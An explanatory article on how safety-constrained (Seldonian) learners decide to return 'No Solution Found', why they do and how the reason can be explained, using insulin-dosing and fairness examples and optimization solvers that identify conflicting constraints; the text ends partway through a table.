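# How a safety-constrained learner should explain why it declined to act

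## What it means for a safe learner to decline, and the reasons it might have

A safety-constrained learner is a program that learns a task from data and may put a solution into use only after showing that the solution is safe. The solution might be a model that predicts whether a borrower will repay, a policy (a rule for choosing what to do in each situation) or a plan for a robot. Most learning programs return the best solution they can find, even when the evidence for it is weak. A safety-constrained learner can also decline, which means that it returns no solution and whatever was in place before stays in place. Researchers have built learners of this kind for lending, predicting students' grades, insulin dosing and training language models.

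When a safe learner declines, it keeps an unproven solution away from the people it could hurt. But the person who asked for the solution goes without it, and often doesn't know why. The learner may have had too few records, or the request may have been impossible to satisfy. Someone who mistakes one reason for the other can spend months collecting data that will never help, or loosen a safety limit that didn't cause the refusal.

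### The certificate

Insulin dosing makes a useful example because a mistake in either direction does harm. People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin before meals to bring down the glucose in their blood. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages health over the long term. Too much can push it dangerously low (hypoglycaemia), with symptoms that run from sweating to confusion, coma and death. Patients often use a bolus calculator, a formula for the size of the injection. The version in the Seldonian Toolkit's *Seldonian reinforcement learning for safe diabetes treatment* is

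injection = (carbohydrate in the meal) / CR + (blood glucose − target glucose) / CF

where CR and CF are two numbers that someone must tune for each patient. Take a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate, a glucose reading of 158 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) and a target of 108. With CR = 10 and CF = 25, the formula gives 6 + 2 = 8 units of insulin. Lowering either setting would raise this dose.

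A learner that tunes the calculator has to choose a pair of values for CR and CF, and this pair is its solution, written θ. The user supplies a function g that measures undesirable behaviour, and θ is acceptable if g(θ) is at most 0. In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017) define g for diabetes as the increase in low blood sugar compared with the patient's starting treatment. New settings are acceptable if they cause no more low blood sugar than the old ones. The user has to recognise a bad day in the glucose record, but need not know which settings produce one.

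The true value of g(θ) is unknown, and the program can only estimate it from past records. It therefore needs a safety certificate, which is a proof or statistical test result showing, with a stated confidence, that a proposed solution meets the safety requirements. Proofs suit systems that engineers can model completely, while programs that learn from data, such as the Seldonian algorithms of Thomas and colleagues, mostly rely on statistical tests.

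Such a test computes an upper confidence bound, a number that will very probably lie above the true g(θ). Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, start from m independent estimates of g(θ), with average z̄ and standard deviation s, and compute

U = z̄ + t · s / √m

where t comes from Student's t distribution and grows with the confidence that the user demands. If U is at most 0, the learner returns θ. If U is above 0, it declines. (The formula is exact only when the average follows a normal distribution, which is a reasonable approximation for large m.)

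Suppose the daily estimates for some new insulin settings average −0.02, an apparent improvement, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the user wants 95% confidence. After 30 days, the margin that the formula adds is about 0.062, so U is about +0.042 and the learner declines. After 400 days with the same settings and the same average, the additional evidence has shrunk the margin to about 0.016, so U is just below zero and the learner returns the settings.

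The 5% left over is delta (δ), the largest allowed probability that the learner returns a solution that breaks a requirement. In symbols, Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ, where a(D) is the solution that algorithm a returns from the data D. Delta describes the procedure, so if one ran the learner on many fresh sets of records, at most about 5 runs in 100 would end with unacceptable settings. The patient's chance of a dangerous low on a given day is a different quantity. *SMC-ES* (2026), a method for designing control policies, uses a separate number for each. With confidence at least 1 − δ, the policy breaks a safety constraint or falls short of its declared performance in at most a share ε of scenarios.

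UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, a plain-language page on Seldonian algorithms, explains that a program with delta set to zero could never act, because it would need certainty and no finite set of records can rule out harm altogether.

The learner may always decline. In *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022) set g to exactly 0 for the answer "No Solution Found", so a refusal counts as acceptable by definition. This convention makes sense where there is something to fall back on. Chittepu and colleagues point out that a practitioner whose new language model fails the test can revert to the base model. Similarly, in the trial protocol *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of 6-month day-and-night automated closed-loop insulin*, a pump that loses its glucose reading returns to its preprogrammed insulin delivery within 30 minutes, so treatment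 continues.

Although a refusal is "acceptable by definition", a patient whose present settings cause frequent lows will go on having them after one. Thomas and colleagues concede that their framework may not suit applications that require a decision. A learner that always declined would also satisfy the guarantee while being useless. Weber and colleagues therefore ask for consistency as well: if an acceptable solution exists, the probability that the learner returns one approaches 1 as the data grow without limit. A long run of refusals on plentiful data is thus some evidence that no acceptable solution exists, but it is weak because the property does not specify how much data is enough.

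### Why a learner declines

Weber and colleagues name two reasons their algorithm might return "No Solution Found", and the output is the same for both. The objectives may be impossible to satisfy at the same time, or there may be too little data to reach the required confidence.

A learner declines for insufficient data when an acceptable solution may exist but it does not yet have enough evidence to certify one. The 30-day refusal above is an example, and the remedy is to gather more records. The formula gives a rough estimate of how many are needed. If the average stays at −0.02, U reaches zero after about 270 days. If the improvement were half as large, the wait would be about four times as long, because the margin shrinks inversely with the square root of m. In the diabetes simulations of Thomas and colleagues, the learner could safely improve on the starting treatment with three to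 six months of data, so a refusal in a patient's first weeks would not be surprising.

More records cannot resolve conflicting constraints, which are requirements that the available solutions can meet separately but not together. The control objectives in *Blood glucose regulation in type 1 diabetic patients* include keeping glucose from dropping below 50 mg/dL and bringing it back under 180 mg/dL within 150 minutes of a meal. For many meals one dose can presumably do both, but injected insulin is slow. *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* reports that its effect peaks at roughly 90 minutes and may last up to 8 hours, with large differences between patients. After a heavy meal, a patient who responds slowly may need so much insulin to meet the deadline that the dose is still working hours later, after the meal has been absorbed, and pushes glucose below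 50. A dose small enough to prevent that would miss the deadline, so someone has to choose which limit to relax.

Meeting one limit can also make another harder to meet, even when it is possible to meet both. In simulations from *Interval Safety Layer Coupled With an Impulsive MPC for Artificial Pancreas*, a controller with a fixed cap on active insulin left glucose too high 32.5% of the time, because the cap blocked the larger doses patients needed when their glucose drifted upward.

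A specification is infeasible if it contains a requirement that no available solution can meet, even when that requirement is considered alone. Rapid-acting insulin begins working about 15 minutes after injection, according to UMass Memorial Health's patient resource *Types of Insulin*. A rule that every injection must lower glucose within 10 minutes therefore excludes every dose, and the only remedy is to change the rule or make other options available. A different insulin can sometimes make a requirement attainable. In *Fast Acting Insulin Aspart Compared with Insulin Aspart*, Ozer, Cooper and colleagues (2021) gave pump users the same test meal with two insulins. One hour later, glucose had risen by an average of about 70 mg/dL with the faster product and about 98 mg/dL with the standard one. At the trial's dose, only the faster of the two would meet a limit of 80 mg/dL on that average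 rise.

Much of the theory of safe learning leaves out impossible requests. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formulation, which assumes that at least one policy meets every constraint. A designer who adopts this assumption has no reason to make the learner report when no such policy exists.

The remaining cause is a search failure, in which an acceptable solution exists and the test could have certified it, but the program did not find it. The right response is to search again. Seldonian learners typically propose one candidate and test only that one. Thomas and colleagues note that poor choices of candidate lead to refusals, and Luo, Hoag and Thomas (2023), in *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees*, add that a search that ignores the fairness requirement may often propose candidates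 that fail. A dosing program might pick the settings that hold glucose closest to target and decline because they narrowly fail the hypoglycaemia limit, when slightly milder settings would have passed.

A report can easily hide why a learner declined. "The evidence was too weak to certify safety" would be true of the settings that the dosing program tested, but false as an explanation of why the patient got nothing. Commercial optimization software has the same problem. The Frontline Solvers help page *Solver could not find a feasible solution* lists conflicting conditions as the first thing to check when that message appears. It also mentions a probability requirement that is too strict, and a setting that lets one search method explore more widely.

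| Reason | What is the case | What the recipient should do |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient data | An acceptable solution may exist, but the evidence cannot yet certify one | Gather data |
| Conflicting constraints | Solutions exist for each requirement alone, and none for all together | Choose between requirements |
| Infeasible specification | At least one requirement has no solution at all | Change that requirement |
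| Search failure | A certifiable solution exists, and the program missed it | Search again |

The two parts of U give some help in telling the reasons apart. When z̄ is below zero and the margin is large, thin data is the likely reason. When z̄ is well above zero and the margin is small, the candidate is almost certainly bad, and more records will only confirm it. The cause could still be a conflict, an impossible requirement or a poor search, because testing one pair of settings reveals little about the others. Showing that nothing can work requires knowledge that applies to every solution, such as the onset time of insulin, which comes from pharmacology and not from the patient's 30 days of records. Where the whole problem is available as explicit equations, some optimization solvers can also return an irreducible infeasible subsystem, a set of constraints that cannot all hold but can once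 any one of them is removed.

### Who receives the reason

The operator is whoever wrote the requirements, such as the physician who set the glucose limits or the bank in Weber and colleagues' running example, which wants to make profitable loans without leaving a disadvantaged group worse off. Operators can use every remedy in the table.

The person affected usually can't use any of them directly. A patient does not set delta, and a loan applicant may never learn that the learner declined, because the bank keeps using its old model. (A classifier with a reject option is different because it withholds a prediction on a single uncertain case, so the refusal concerns one particular person.) The affected person needs to know which treatment or rule now applies to them, and whether they can do anything to change it.

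Someone else may just be trying to pass the test, such as a vendor with a launch date who needs a certificate more than a safe product. Gaming means using an explanation to get approval without improving what the test is meant to measure. Weber and colleagues acknowledge a related danger in a footnote, which is that an adversary could use their method to enforce bias, since the algorithm guarantees whatever g the user writes down.

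One person can fill two of these roles. *Safety of User-Initiated Intensification of Insulin Delivery Using Cambridge Hybrid Closed-Loop Algorithm* describes automated pumps whose built-in limits stop them from delivering enough insulin during illness or after fatty meals. Users then add doses by hand, and risk overcorrecting into low blood sugar. They have a sensible reason to work around the safety limit, and they are also the people it protects.

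### Four standards for a reason

A stated reason should be true. The test is whether fixing the stated problem would have changed the outcome. If a program cites insufficient data but would still have declined with ten times as many records, the reason was false, even if the data were scarce.

The stated reason should also be something the recipient can act on. Ozer and colleagues logged 1,194 occasions on which an insulin pump left its automatic mode, and 317 of them, more than a quarter, carry the label "unidentified", which nobody can act on. In *Mitigating iftar-related glycemic excursions in adolescents and young adults*, a trial with a newer pump, common reasons for leaving automatic mode included an uncalibrated sensor and an expired one. Both are kinds of missing data that the patient can fix in minutes.

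The learner's reason should be no longer than needed. For example, an operator with forty requirements needs to know only which two conflict, and a patient whose sensor has expired doesn't need the confidence bound.

Finally, giving the reason must not weaken the safety guarantee. Advice on what to try next can weaken it openly. Frontline Solvers suggests that a user whose constraint must hold with 95% probability might relax the figure to 90% and solve again. That may well produce a solution, but it doubles the permitted rate of violations. Revealing details about the data can also weaken the guarantee, in a way that can be harder to see. Thomas and colleagues divide the records into candidate data, which the program uses to choose a solution, and safety data, which it uses only for the test, because choosing a candidate with knowledge of the safety data could bias the result. For a similar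 reason, Luo and colleagues do not test a second candidate after the first has failed, since repeated tries make a lucky pass more likely. If a refusal describes exactly how the candidate failed on the safety data, whoever designs the next one, honest or not, gains that knowledge, and if the next test reuses the same data, delta no longer limits the risk as promised. A reason based only on the candidate data, or on outside facts such as how fast insulin acts, avoids this problem.

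## The Seldonian algorithm and its answer "No Solution Found"

An algorithm is Seldonian if it keeps the probability of returning an unacceptable solution within delta, whatever method it uses. The name comes from Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019), the journal version of the framework, uses such algorithms to predict students' grades and to tune insulin settings. If a Seldonian algorithm cannot certify any solution, it returns only No Solution Found (NSF). It gives this same answer whether the patient needs another month of records or the physician has asked for something impossible.

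### From data to an answer

UMass' *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, a tutorial for programmers, gives a basic version in four steps.

1. Split the records into candidate data and safety data. For grade prediction, Thomas and colleagues put 20% in the first part and 80% in the second.
2. Search for the solution that performs best on the candidate data, among those that the program predicts will pass the safety test. This solution is the candidate.
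3. Using only the safety data, compute U, the upper confidence bound on the candidate's g.
4. If U is at most 0 for every requirement, return the candidate. Otherwise return NSF.

The prediction in step 2 uses the same formula as the real test, but takes the average and standard deviation from the candidate data. It tends to be too optimistic because the search compares many solutions and favours those that happened to look good on these records, so the winner usually does worse on fresh ones. The tutorial compensates by doubling the margin in the prediction, which it calls "a hack". With 100 safety records, a standard deviation of 0.5 and delta at 0.05, the real test requires an average of about −0.083 or lower, while the search requires about −0.166 or lower. The larger margin makes the chosen candidate more likely to pass, but the search may skip solutions that the test would have certified.

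Step 2 produces a candidate even when the program predicts that every solution will fail. In the pseudocode of Thomas and colleagues, such solutions receive a penalty that grows with their predicted bound, so the search submits whichever comes closest to passing. The program therefore makes a prediction before it uses the safety data, and that prediction can help explain a failure. If it predicted a pass and the candidate failed, the candidate data probably made the candidate look safer than it was. If it predicted a failure, the search found no solution with enough predicted margin. NSF doesn't distinguish these cases, but a programmer could report which one occurred without revealing anything about the safety data.

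### How often the learner finds a solution

For the grade experiment, Thomas and colleagues used records of 43,303 students in Brazil. The learner had to predict each student's grade point average (GPA) over the first three semesters from nine entrance exam scores. The undesirable behaviour was a gap of more than 0.05 grade points between the average prediction errors for men and women, with delta set to 0.05. Ordinary linear regression, a neural network and a random forest all had gaps of 0.27 or 0.28, because their predictions were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions had gaps of 0.03 or less, but their predictions were slightly less accurate overall.

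The researchers trained each version 43,303 times, leaving out a different student each time, and none ever returned NSF. Any two of those training sets were identical except for one student, so this was close to repeating the same experiment and is only weak evidence that refusals are rare. The result shows that about 43,000 records were enough for this requirement, but it shows very little about what happens with 500.

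A second experiment on the same students is more informative about refusals. The learner now had to predict only whether a student's GPA would be above 3.0, under five different definitions of fairness, and the researchers drew 250 random samples at each of several sizes. The chance of getting a solution grew with sample size and was low at some of the smaller sizes. Two competing methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, always returned a classifier, but each method broke the fairness limit under at least one definition.

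Whether a learner has enough data also depends on which test it uses. Student's t-test relies on an approximation, so Thomas and colleagues call learners that use it "quasi-Seldonian". Hoeffding's inequality is stricter. It holds for any distribution whose values stay within a known range, but requires a wider margin. On simulated job applicants, the t-test version needed around 10,000 records before it returned a solution more often than not, while the Hoeffding version needed around 300,000. An employer with 50,000 records would therefore probably get a model from the t-test version and NSF from the Hoeffding version.

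### The diabetes simulation

The insulin learner works differently because it has only 27 candidates, each a range of values for the bolus calculator's two settings, CR and CF. It tests all 27 on the same records, without splitting the data. Testing more candidates makes it more likely that one will pass by chance, so each test has to be stricter. The learner divides delta by 28 (27 candidates plus the present treatment), so each bound has an error probability of about 0.18%. This relies on the union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one error is no greater than the sum of the separate probabilities.

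The records came from a metabolic simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials. Each simulated day used a random pair of settings from a range that a physician might have chosen. A candidate covers a quarter of that range, so the learner evaluates it on the roughly one in four days whose settings fell inside it.

Over 200 trials with one simulated adult, the learner sometimes found new settings after a month, frequently did from about 75 days, and always did by about 180. It never increased low blood sugar, while a similar learner without the safety requirement often did when it had little data. The unconstrained learner became safe in about 95% of trials at roughly 75 days, when the Seldonian learner began returning solutions often. So the early refusals in this case were mostly warranted, and they ended at about the time they were no longer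 useful.

More days of treatment would not have helped if every day had used the same settings because, as Thomas and colleagues point out, the learner could not then evaluate any alternative. A patient who is told to "gather more data" and keeps the same settings may collect years of useless records. The patient also needs to know that the settings must vary, and within what limits.

The way the requirement is written also affects how much data the learner needs. The original definition of g penalised low readings in proportion to their severity. When the researchers instead counted only the time spent below 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), the learner needed more data. They attribute this to the original measure picking up a wider range of readings, so that each day provides more information. A physician might get an answer sooner by writing the same concern as a graded penalty.

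### The same output for an impossible request

Thomas and colleagues describe NSF as the algorithm's way of stating "I cannot do what was requested." That is a fair description when the request is impossible, but they also note, as Weber and colleagues do, that a learner may return NSF because data are scarce.

The diabetes simulation contains an example of each. One variant required that time above 180 mg/dL not increase, and the learner returned NSF in every trial, even with a year of data. The researchers then verified that each of the 27 candidates either broke this limit or made the treatment worse overall, by their combined score for high and low blood sugar. A refusal after 20 days under the first requirement looked the same as a refusal after a year under the second, and it took this separate check to tell them apart. The check is easy for a simulated patient, but for a real one it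 would mean trying out settings that might be dangerous.

The limit on high blood sugar was technically feasible. A candidate that met it but made treatment worse overall would have satisfied the rules, and the published procedure could have returned it. The limit conflicted with the goal of improving the treatment, and that conflict depended on the starting settings. When the same patient began with much worse settings, the learner reduced both high and low blood sugar.

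### What the consistency theorem promises

Weber and colleagues prove that their learner is consistent, so with enough data it will almost certainly find an acceptable solution if one exists. But the theorem has conditions, so a long run of refusals doesn't necessarily mean that no acceptable solution exists, as a tutorial experiment illustrates.

In UMass' *Plotting*, a learner had to fit a line whose mean squared error lay between 1.25 and 2.0, with delta set to 0.1 for each limit. The experiment ran 1,000 trials at each data set size, from 32 to 65,536 records. The chance of returning a solution rose with the amount of data at first, then levelled off at around 80%. Acceptable solutions existed, because most runs returned one. The tutorial leaves open whether this version of the algorithm is consistent.

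A rough calculation suggests an explanation for the missing 20%. The search minimizes error, so it picks a candidate that is only just predicted to pass. That candidate's average on the candidate data is exactly two margins below zero, and it fails if its average on the safety data is higher by more than one margin. More data shrinks the margin and the random difference between the two averages at the same rate, so the chance of passing is about 82% at any data size, given an even split and delta at 0.1. The remaining refusals are search failures, since a slightly more cautious candidate would have passed.

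Weber and colleagues avoid this problem by making the search favour candidates whose predicted bound lies below a fixed negative number, however many records there are. The proof has two parts. First, as data accumulate, the estimates of g approach the true values, so the search eventually stops choosing candidates that are unacceptable or nearly so. Second, the chosen candidate stays a minimum distance from the limit while the margin in the safety test shrinks towards zero, so the candidate's chance of passing approaches 1.

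For this to work, at least one solution must lie further inside the limit than the cushion requires, the search must find the best-scoring candidate, and g must vary fairly smoothly from one model to the next. If refusals continue indefinitely, there may be no acceptable solution, the only acceptable ones may sit right at the limit, or the search may be poor.

In their experiment, the task was to predict which young people leaving foster care in the United States would find a full-time job, without making long-term outcomes worse for either Black or White youth than under the existing classifier. The researchers simulated each outcome as a mixture of the classifier's prediction, with weight α, and random variation. With α at 0.9, the learner found no solutions with fewer than 1,000 records, but found one in 91% of trials with 4,096. Solutions became rarer as α approached zero. When α is zero,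 the predictions have no effect on outcomes, so no classifier can do harm. But g is then about zero for every classifier, so the learner would almost always decline, regardless of how many records it had. Its declining would therefore not prove that there was a conflict.

### One refusal worked through

Suppose that the safety data hold 100 records, and that the estimates of g for the candidate average −0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Delta is 0.05, so t is about 1.66 and

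U = −0.02 + 1.66 × 0.5 / √100 ≈ 0.063

The learner returns NSF. If −0.02 and 0.5 were the true values, the candidate would be acceptable and the cause would be insufficient data. One can then work out how much more is needed. For an even chance of passing, the margin must shrink to 0.02:

m = (1.645 × 0.5 / 0.02)² ≈ 1,700

For a 90% chance, the candidate needs additional room for bad luck, which adds 1.282 to the multiplier:

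m = ((1.645 + 1.282) × 0.5 / 0.02)² ≈ 5,400

Hoeffding's inequality would be more demanding. If g can range from −1 to 1, an even chance takes about 15,000 records.

All of these figures take the average of −0.02 at face value, and 100 records do not justify that. The standard error is 0.05, two and a half times the size of the apparent improvement. A candidate exactly at the limit would produce an average this low, or lower, about a third of the time. A candidate with a true g of +0.03, which is unacceptable, would do so about 16% of the time. The chance of passing depends heavily on which of these is the case:

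| True g of the candidate | 100 records | 1,700 records | 5,400 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 26% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| −0.02 | 11% | 50% | 90% |
| −0.01 | 7% | 21% | 43% |
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| +0.02 | 2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

An operator who collects 5,400 records based on the first estimate may get a certificate, or may only confirm that the candidate was bad. It would be accurate to tell the operator that there is not yet enough evidence to determine whether this candidate is safe. The figure of 5,400 records is a guess, and the operator should know how uncertain it is before paying for the data.

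Now suppose the average had been +0.20, with everything else the same. U is about 0.283, and the learner again returns NSF. But here, subtracting the margin instead of adding it gives a lower bound of about 0.117, which is above zero, so we can conclude with 95% confidence that the candidate is unsafe. Another candidate might still pass easily.

Thomas and colleagues mention a weaker standard, under which a learner could return a solution unless a third party, using the same data, could show with high confidence that it was unacceptable. Of the two candidates, only the one at −0.02 would meet this standard. They do not recommend it, because it gives no satisfying guarantee about behaviour and almost any solution would pass when there are few records. Used only to explain a refusal, however, the reverse test does not have these drawbacks, and it separates "unproven" from "shown to be unsafe".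 It would be better to run it on the candidate data, since details of a failure on the safety data can compromise any later test that uses the same records.

### What it takes to show that nothing can pass

Neither of these refusals gives any information about the other solutions. Showing that no acceptable solution exists requires a lower bound on g that is above zero for every available solution at once.

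Consider 1,000 models, a g between −1 and 1, and 10,000 records. Weber and colleagues state Hoeffding's inequality in a form that gives a lower bound for one model: with probability at least 1 − δ, the true g is no smaller than the sample mean minus (b − a) · √(ln(1/δ) / 2m), where a and b are the ends of the range. For the bound to hold for all 1,000 models together, the union bound requires dividing δ by 1,000. With δ at 0.05, the margin becomes

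2 × √(ln(1,000 / 0.05) / 20,000) ≈ 0.045

If all 1,000 sample means exceed about 0.045, we can conclude with 95% confidence that no model in the set is acceptable. If even one model has a sample mean of 0.03, we can't rule out that it is acceptable.

The number of models has little effect on the data required. The margin would be about 0.024 for one model and about 0.058 for a million. Models that are only slightly unsafe take far more data to rule out, about 20 million records if one of the 1,000 has a true g of 0.001. Where g measures harm relative to the present treatment, g is exactly zero for the present settings, so no amount of data can rule them out. "No solution exists" can then mean only that no change would be acceptable.

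Most learners also choose from a continuous range of models rather than a list. CR and CF can take any value in an interval. A learner can test a grid of points instead, if we know how fast g can change between them. If moving from any setting to the nearest grid point changes g by at most 0.01, the sample means on a grid of 1,000 points must exceed about 0.055 instead of 0.045. This is practical for two settings. A network with 100 weights and ten grid values per weight would have 10¹⁰⁰ grid points. The margin would still be only about 0.22, but no computer could check that many sample means.

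A learner choosing from a short list of policies may be able to prove that none of them is safe. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) describes a learner for agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar teammates. The learner tests every policy on a list, returns the best performer among those that pass, and answers "NO SOLUTION" if none does. With a suitable correction for the number of tests, it could also compute lower bounds while testing each policy and report whether it had ruled out the whole list or left some policies undecided.

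### Conflicts that more records cannot cure

A short argument can sometimes rule out every model without examining any of them. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a user who wants two groups to have similar average predictions and similar average prediction errors. A prediction error is the prediction minus the actual outcome, so the gap between the groups in average predictions, minus the gap in average errors, always equals the gap in average outcomes. If the groups' true averages differ by 0.3 grade points, the sizes of the other two gaps must add up to at least 0.3, and no model can keep both below 0.1. To prove that no model can keep both below 0.1, the program only has to show that the true averages differ by more than 0.2. This test of one number does not get harder as the set of models grows.

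A better-known conflict concerns error rates. Suppose a university wants to predict which students will reach a GPA of 3.0, and that half of group A and a fifth of group B will do so. These shares are the base rates. The university wants equal precision, meaning that the same share of positive predictions is correct in both groups. It also wants equal miss rates, meaning that the classifier overlooks the same share of the students who will succeed. The available classifier has a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2. With 1,000 students in each group, the rest is arithmetic:

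| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Students who will reach 3.0 | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, correctly predicted | 400 | 160 |
| All students predicted to reach 3.0 | 500 | 200 |
| Wrongly predicted to reach 3.0 | 100 | 40 |
| Students who will not reach 3.0 | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The false positive rate is the share of students who will not reach 3.0 but whom the classifier predicts will. If the university also wants this rate to be equal, it has asked for the impossible. In general, with base rate p,

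false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − miss rate)

The last two factors are the same for both groups, so the base rates alone determine the ratio, which here is always four to one. The rates can be equal only if the classifier makes no false positives. Alexandra Chouldechova derived this relationship in a 2017 paper on predicting reoffending, and Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a closely related result in 2016. Weber and colleagues cite the 2016 result as an example of objectives that no classifier can satisfy together.

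Dropping any one of the three requirements removes the conflict. Adding more students does not, because it only gives more accurate estimates of the same rates. Adding information about each student might help if the university can tolerate a small difference in false positive rates. If this information raised the precision to 0.93, the false positive rates would fall to about 0.06 and 0.015, which would satisfy a limit of 0.05 on the gap. An explanation that cites a conflict and rules out more data as a remedy should therefore specify whether that means more students or more information about each student.

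### Two recent alternatives to a bare refusal

Some newer methods avoid the yes-or-no answer. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from an old policy known to be safe and a new one that promises better results. It caps how much more likely any action can become than it was under the old policy. It uses data from the old policy to set the cap so that the expected rate of violations stays within the user's limit. When the data support little change, the cap is low and the resulting policy is almost the same as the old one. The operator always gets a usable policy, but may not notice that it has barely changed, or learn why. Reporting the cap would at least show how much change was allowed.

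*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) keeps a definite stopping point and ensures that the learner can reach it for only one reason. The learner controls a system, such as a robot, whose movements it can predict only roughly at first. Before each trial run, it draws on a collection of models of how the robot might behave. The next policy must keep the expected penalty for unsafe events below a limit in every model. To meet an exploration requirement, it must also take the robot through situations uncertain enough to be worth learning from. The learner continues as long as some policy meets both requirements.

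If the learner stops because no policy meets all its requirements, two conditions ensure that the exploration requirement is responsible. First, at least one initial policy must be safe, with room to spare, under every model of the robot compatible with what the designers know. Second, the learner's error bars must contain the robot's true behaviour, which provably happens with high probability under the stated assumptions. The initial policy then continues to satisfy the safety limit in every sampled model, so the safety requirements alone can always be met. A stop therefore means that no safe policy would teach the learner enough to justify another run. The learner then drops the exploration requirement and returns the best safe policy it can find. With high probability, this happens after a finite number of runs, and the policy is close to the best that the learner could have reached by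 safe steps.

This infers the reason for stopping from assumptions, so it is only as reliable as they are. If the designers built their initial knowledge from a simulator that overestimates tyre grip, there may be no safe policy to start from, and the learner would stop in the same way. It would also stop if the solver overlooked a valid policy. In a test on a remote-controlled race car, the researchers replaced the models used in their proofs with neural networks and took the initial knowledge from recorded drives, so the theoretical guarantee does not carry over directly. After stopping, the learner's final step is to solve the problem again without the exploration requirement, which provides a partial check. If it still finds no policy, either the assumptions or the solver failed, and the operator should not conclude that the robot has finished learning.

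## Optimization solvers that name the constraints in conflict

An optimization solver is a program that takes a list of explicit constraints and searches for values that satisfy all of them, usually the best such values. Airlines use solvers to schedule crews, and manufacturers use them to plan production. Because every constraint is explicit, a solver can sometimes prove that no solution exists, which a Seldonian learner can rarely do from its records alone. The solver can then identify the constraints responsible.

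### None found, or none exists

A Seldonian learner returns only NSF when it finds no solution, but the commercial solver Hexaly distinguishes two cases. Hexaly's documentation page *Infeasibility and inconsistency* explains that INFEASIBLE means the solver found no solution but could not prove that none exists, so a longer search might still succeed. INCONSISTENT means the solver proved that no solution exists, so the operator has to change the request. The names can mislead because most writers on optimization use "infeasible" for the proven case.

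In an example from Hexaly, a variable x must be 0 or 1, and y must be a whole number between 0 and 100. One constraint requires 3x + y to be at least 20. Another requires y³ to be at most 250, so y can be at most 6, because 7³ is 343. The largest possible value of 3x + y is then 9, so the two constraints can't both be met. Hexaly names these two and leaves out a third, which concerns other variables.

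### A proof by addition

Suppose a diabetes clinic is planning its week, with x sessions for new patients and y sessions for follow-up visits. It needs at least 6 of the first kind and at least 5 of the second. Its staff can run 10 sessions in total, and the room for new patients is free for 8. (The clinic can run part of a session, so x and y may be fractions.)

The conflict is easy to see because 6 + 5 is more than 10, but a solver needs a method that also works on thousands of constraints. It can write every constraint in "at most" form, multiply each by a number that is zero or positive, and add the results.

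| Constraint | In "at most" form | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| x ≥ 6 | −x ≤ −6 | 1 |
| y ≥ 5 | −y ≤ −5 | 1 |
| x + y ≤ 10 | x + y ≤ 10 | 1 |
| x ≤ 8 | x ≤ 8 | 0 |
| Sum | 0 ≤ −1 | |

No plan can satisfy the first three constraints, because any plan that did would make the last line true, and the last line is false. The clinic can confirm this without trusting the solver.

Farkas' lemma guarantees that a proof of this kind exists whenever linear constraints have no solution. Write the whole list as Av ≤ b, where v holds the variables, each row of A holds the coefficients of one constraint, and b holds the limits. Then no v satisfies the list exactly when there are multipliers λ ≥ 0 with

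λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0

One direction of the lemma is easy to prove. If such multipliers exist and some v satisfied every constraint, then 0 = λᵀAv ≤ λᵀb < 0, a contradiction. The lemma's main claim is the converse, that suitable multipliers exist whenever the constraints conflict. *Statistical inference and feasibility determination* (2018) gives an equivalent version for equations with non-negative variables.

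The multipliers also show how much the clinic must loosen the constraints. The sum is off by 1, so the clinic must loosen the first three constraints by at least 1 in total. Loosening the room limit does not help, because its multiplier is zero.

The lemma does not cover variables that must be whole numbers. If a clinic had to run a whole number of sessions between 5.2 and 5.8, it would have no options. But no weighted sum of the two limits gives a contradiction, because 5.5 satisfies both. The solver has to split the problem into cases (at most 5, or at least 6) and refute each one, and a large problem can have millions of cases. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon et al., 2025) describes an open-source solver that can write such a proof to a file for an independent program to check.

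SCIP's new exact mode also matters here, because most solvers work with rounded numbers, and rounding can create or hide a conflict. *Lower Bounds for Minimum-Cardinality Infeasible Subsystems in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (Fischetti, 2026) gives an example of each. One test problem has an equation with the coefficient 0.9, which a computer stores as a slightly different binary fraction. The equation as written has a whole-number solution in the permitted range (0.9 × 60 + 3 = 57), but the stored version has none. In another problem, two solvers declared a set of 118 elements contradictory. The set was contradictory as written, but its rounded version had a solution, with values as large as 10²⁴.

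### Two ways to find the conflict

The clinic's first three constraints form an irreducible infeasible subsystem (IIS) because any two of them can hold together, but all three cannot. The full set of four is not an IIS, because removing the room limit still leaves a contradiction.

For linear constraints, a solver can read an IIS from the Farkas multipliers. If the multipliers are at a corner of the set of all valid ones, the constraints with non-zero multipliers form an IIS. *Diagnosing Infeasible Optimization Problems Using Large Language Models* (Chen, Constante-Flores and Li, 2023) cites a 1990 source for this result.

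The deletion filter needs no multipliers, so it also works with integer variables and nonlinear constraints. It removes one constraint at a time and uses the solver to check whether the rest can all be satisfied at once. If they can, the removed constraint was essential to the conflict, and the filter puts it back. Otherwise, the filter leaves it out permanently.

| Constraint removed | Can the rest hold together? | What the filter does |
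|---|---|---|
| x ≥ 6 | Yes, with x = 5 and y = 5 | Puts it back |
| y ≥ 5 | Yes, with x = 6 and y = 4 | Puts it back |
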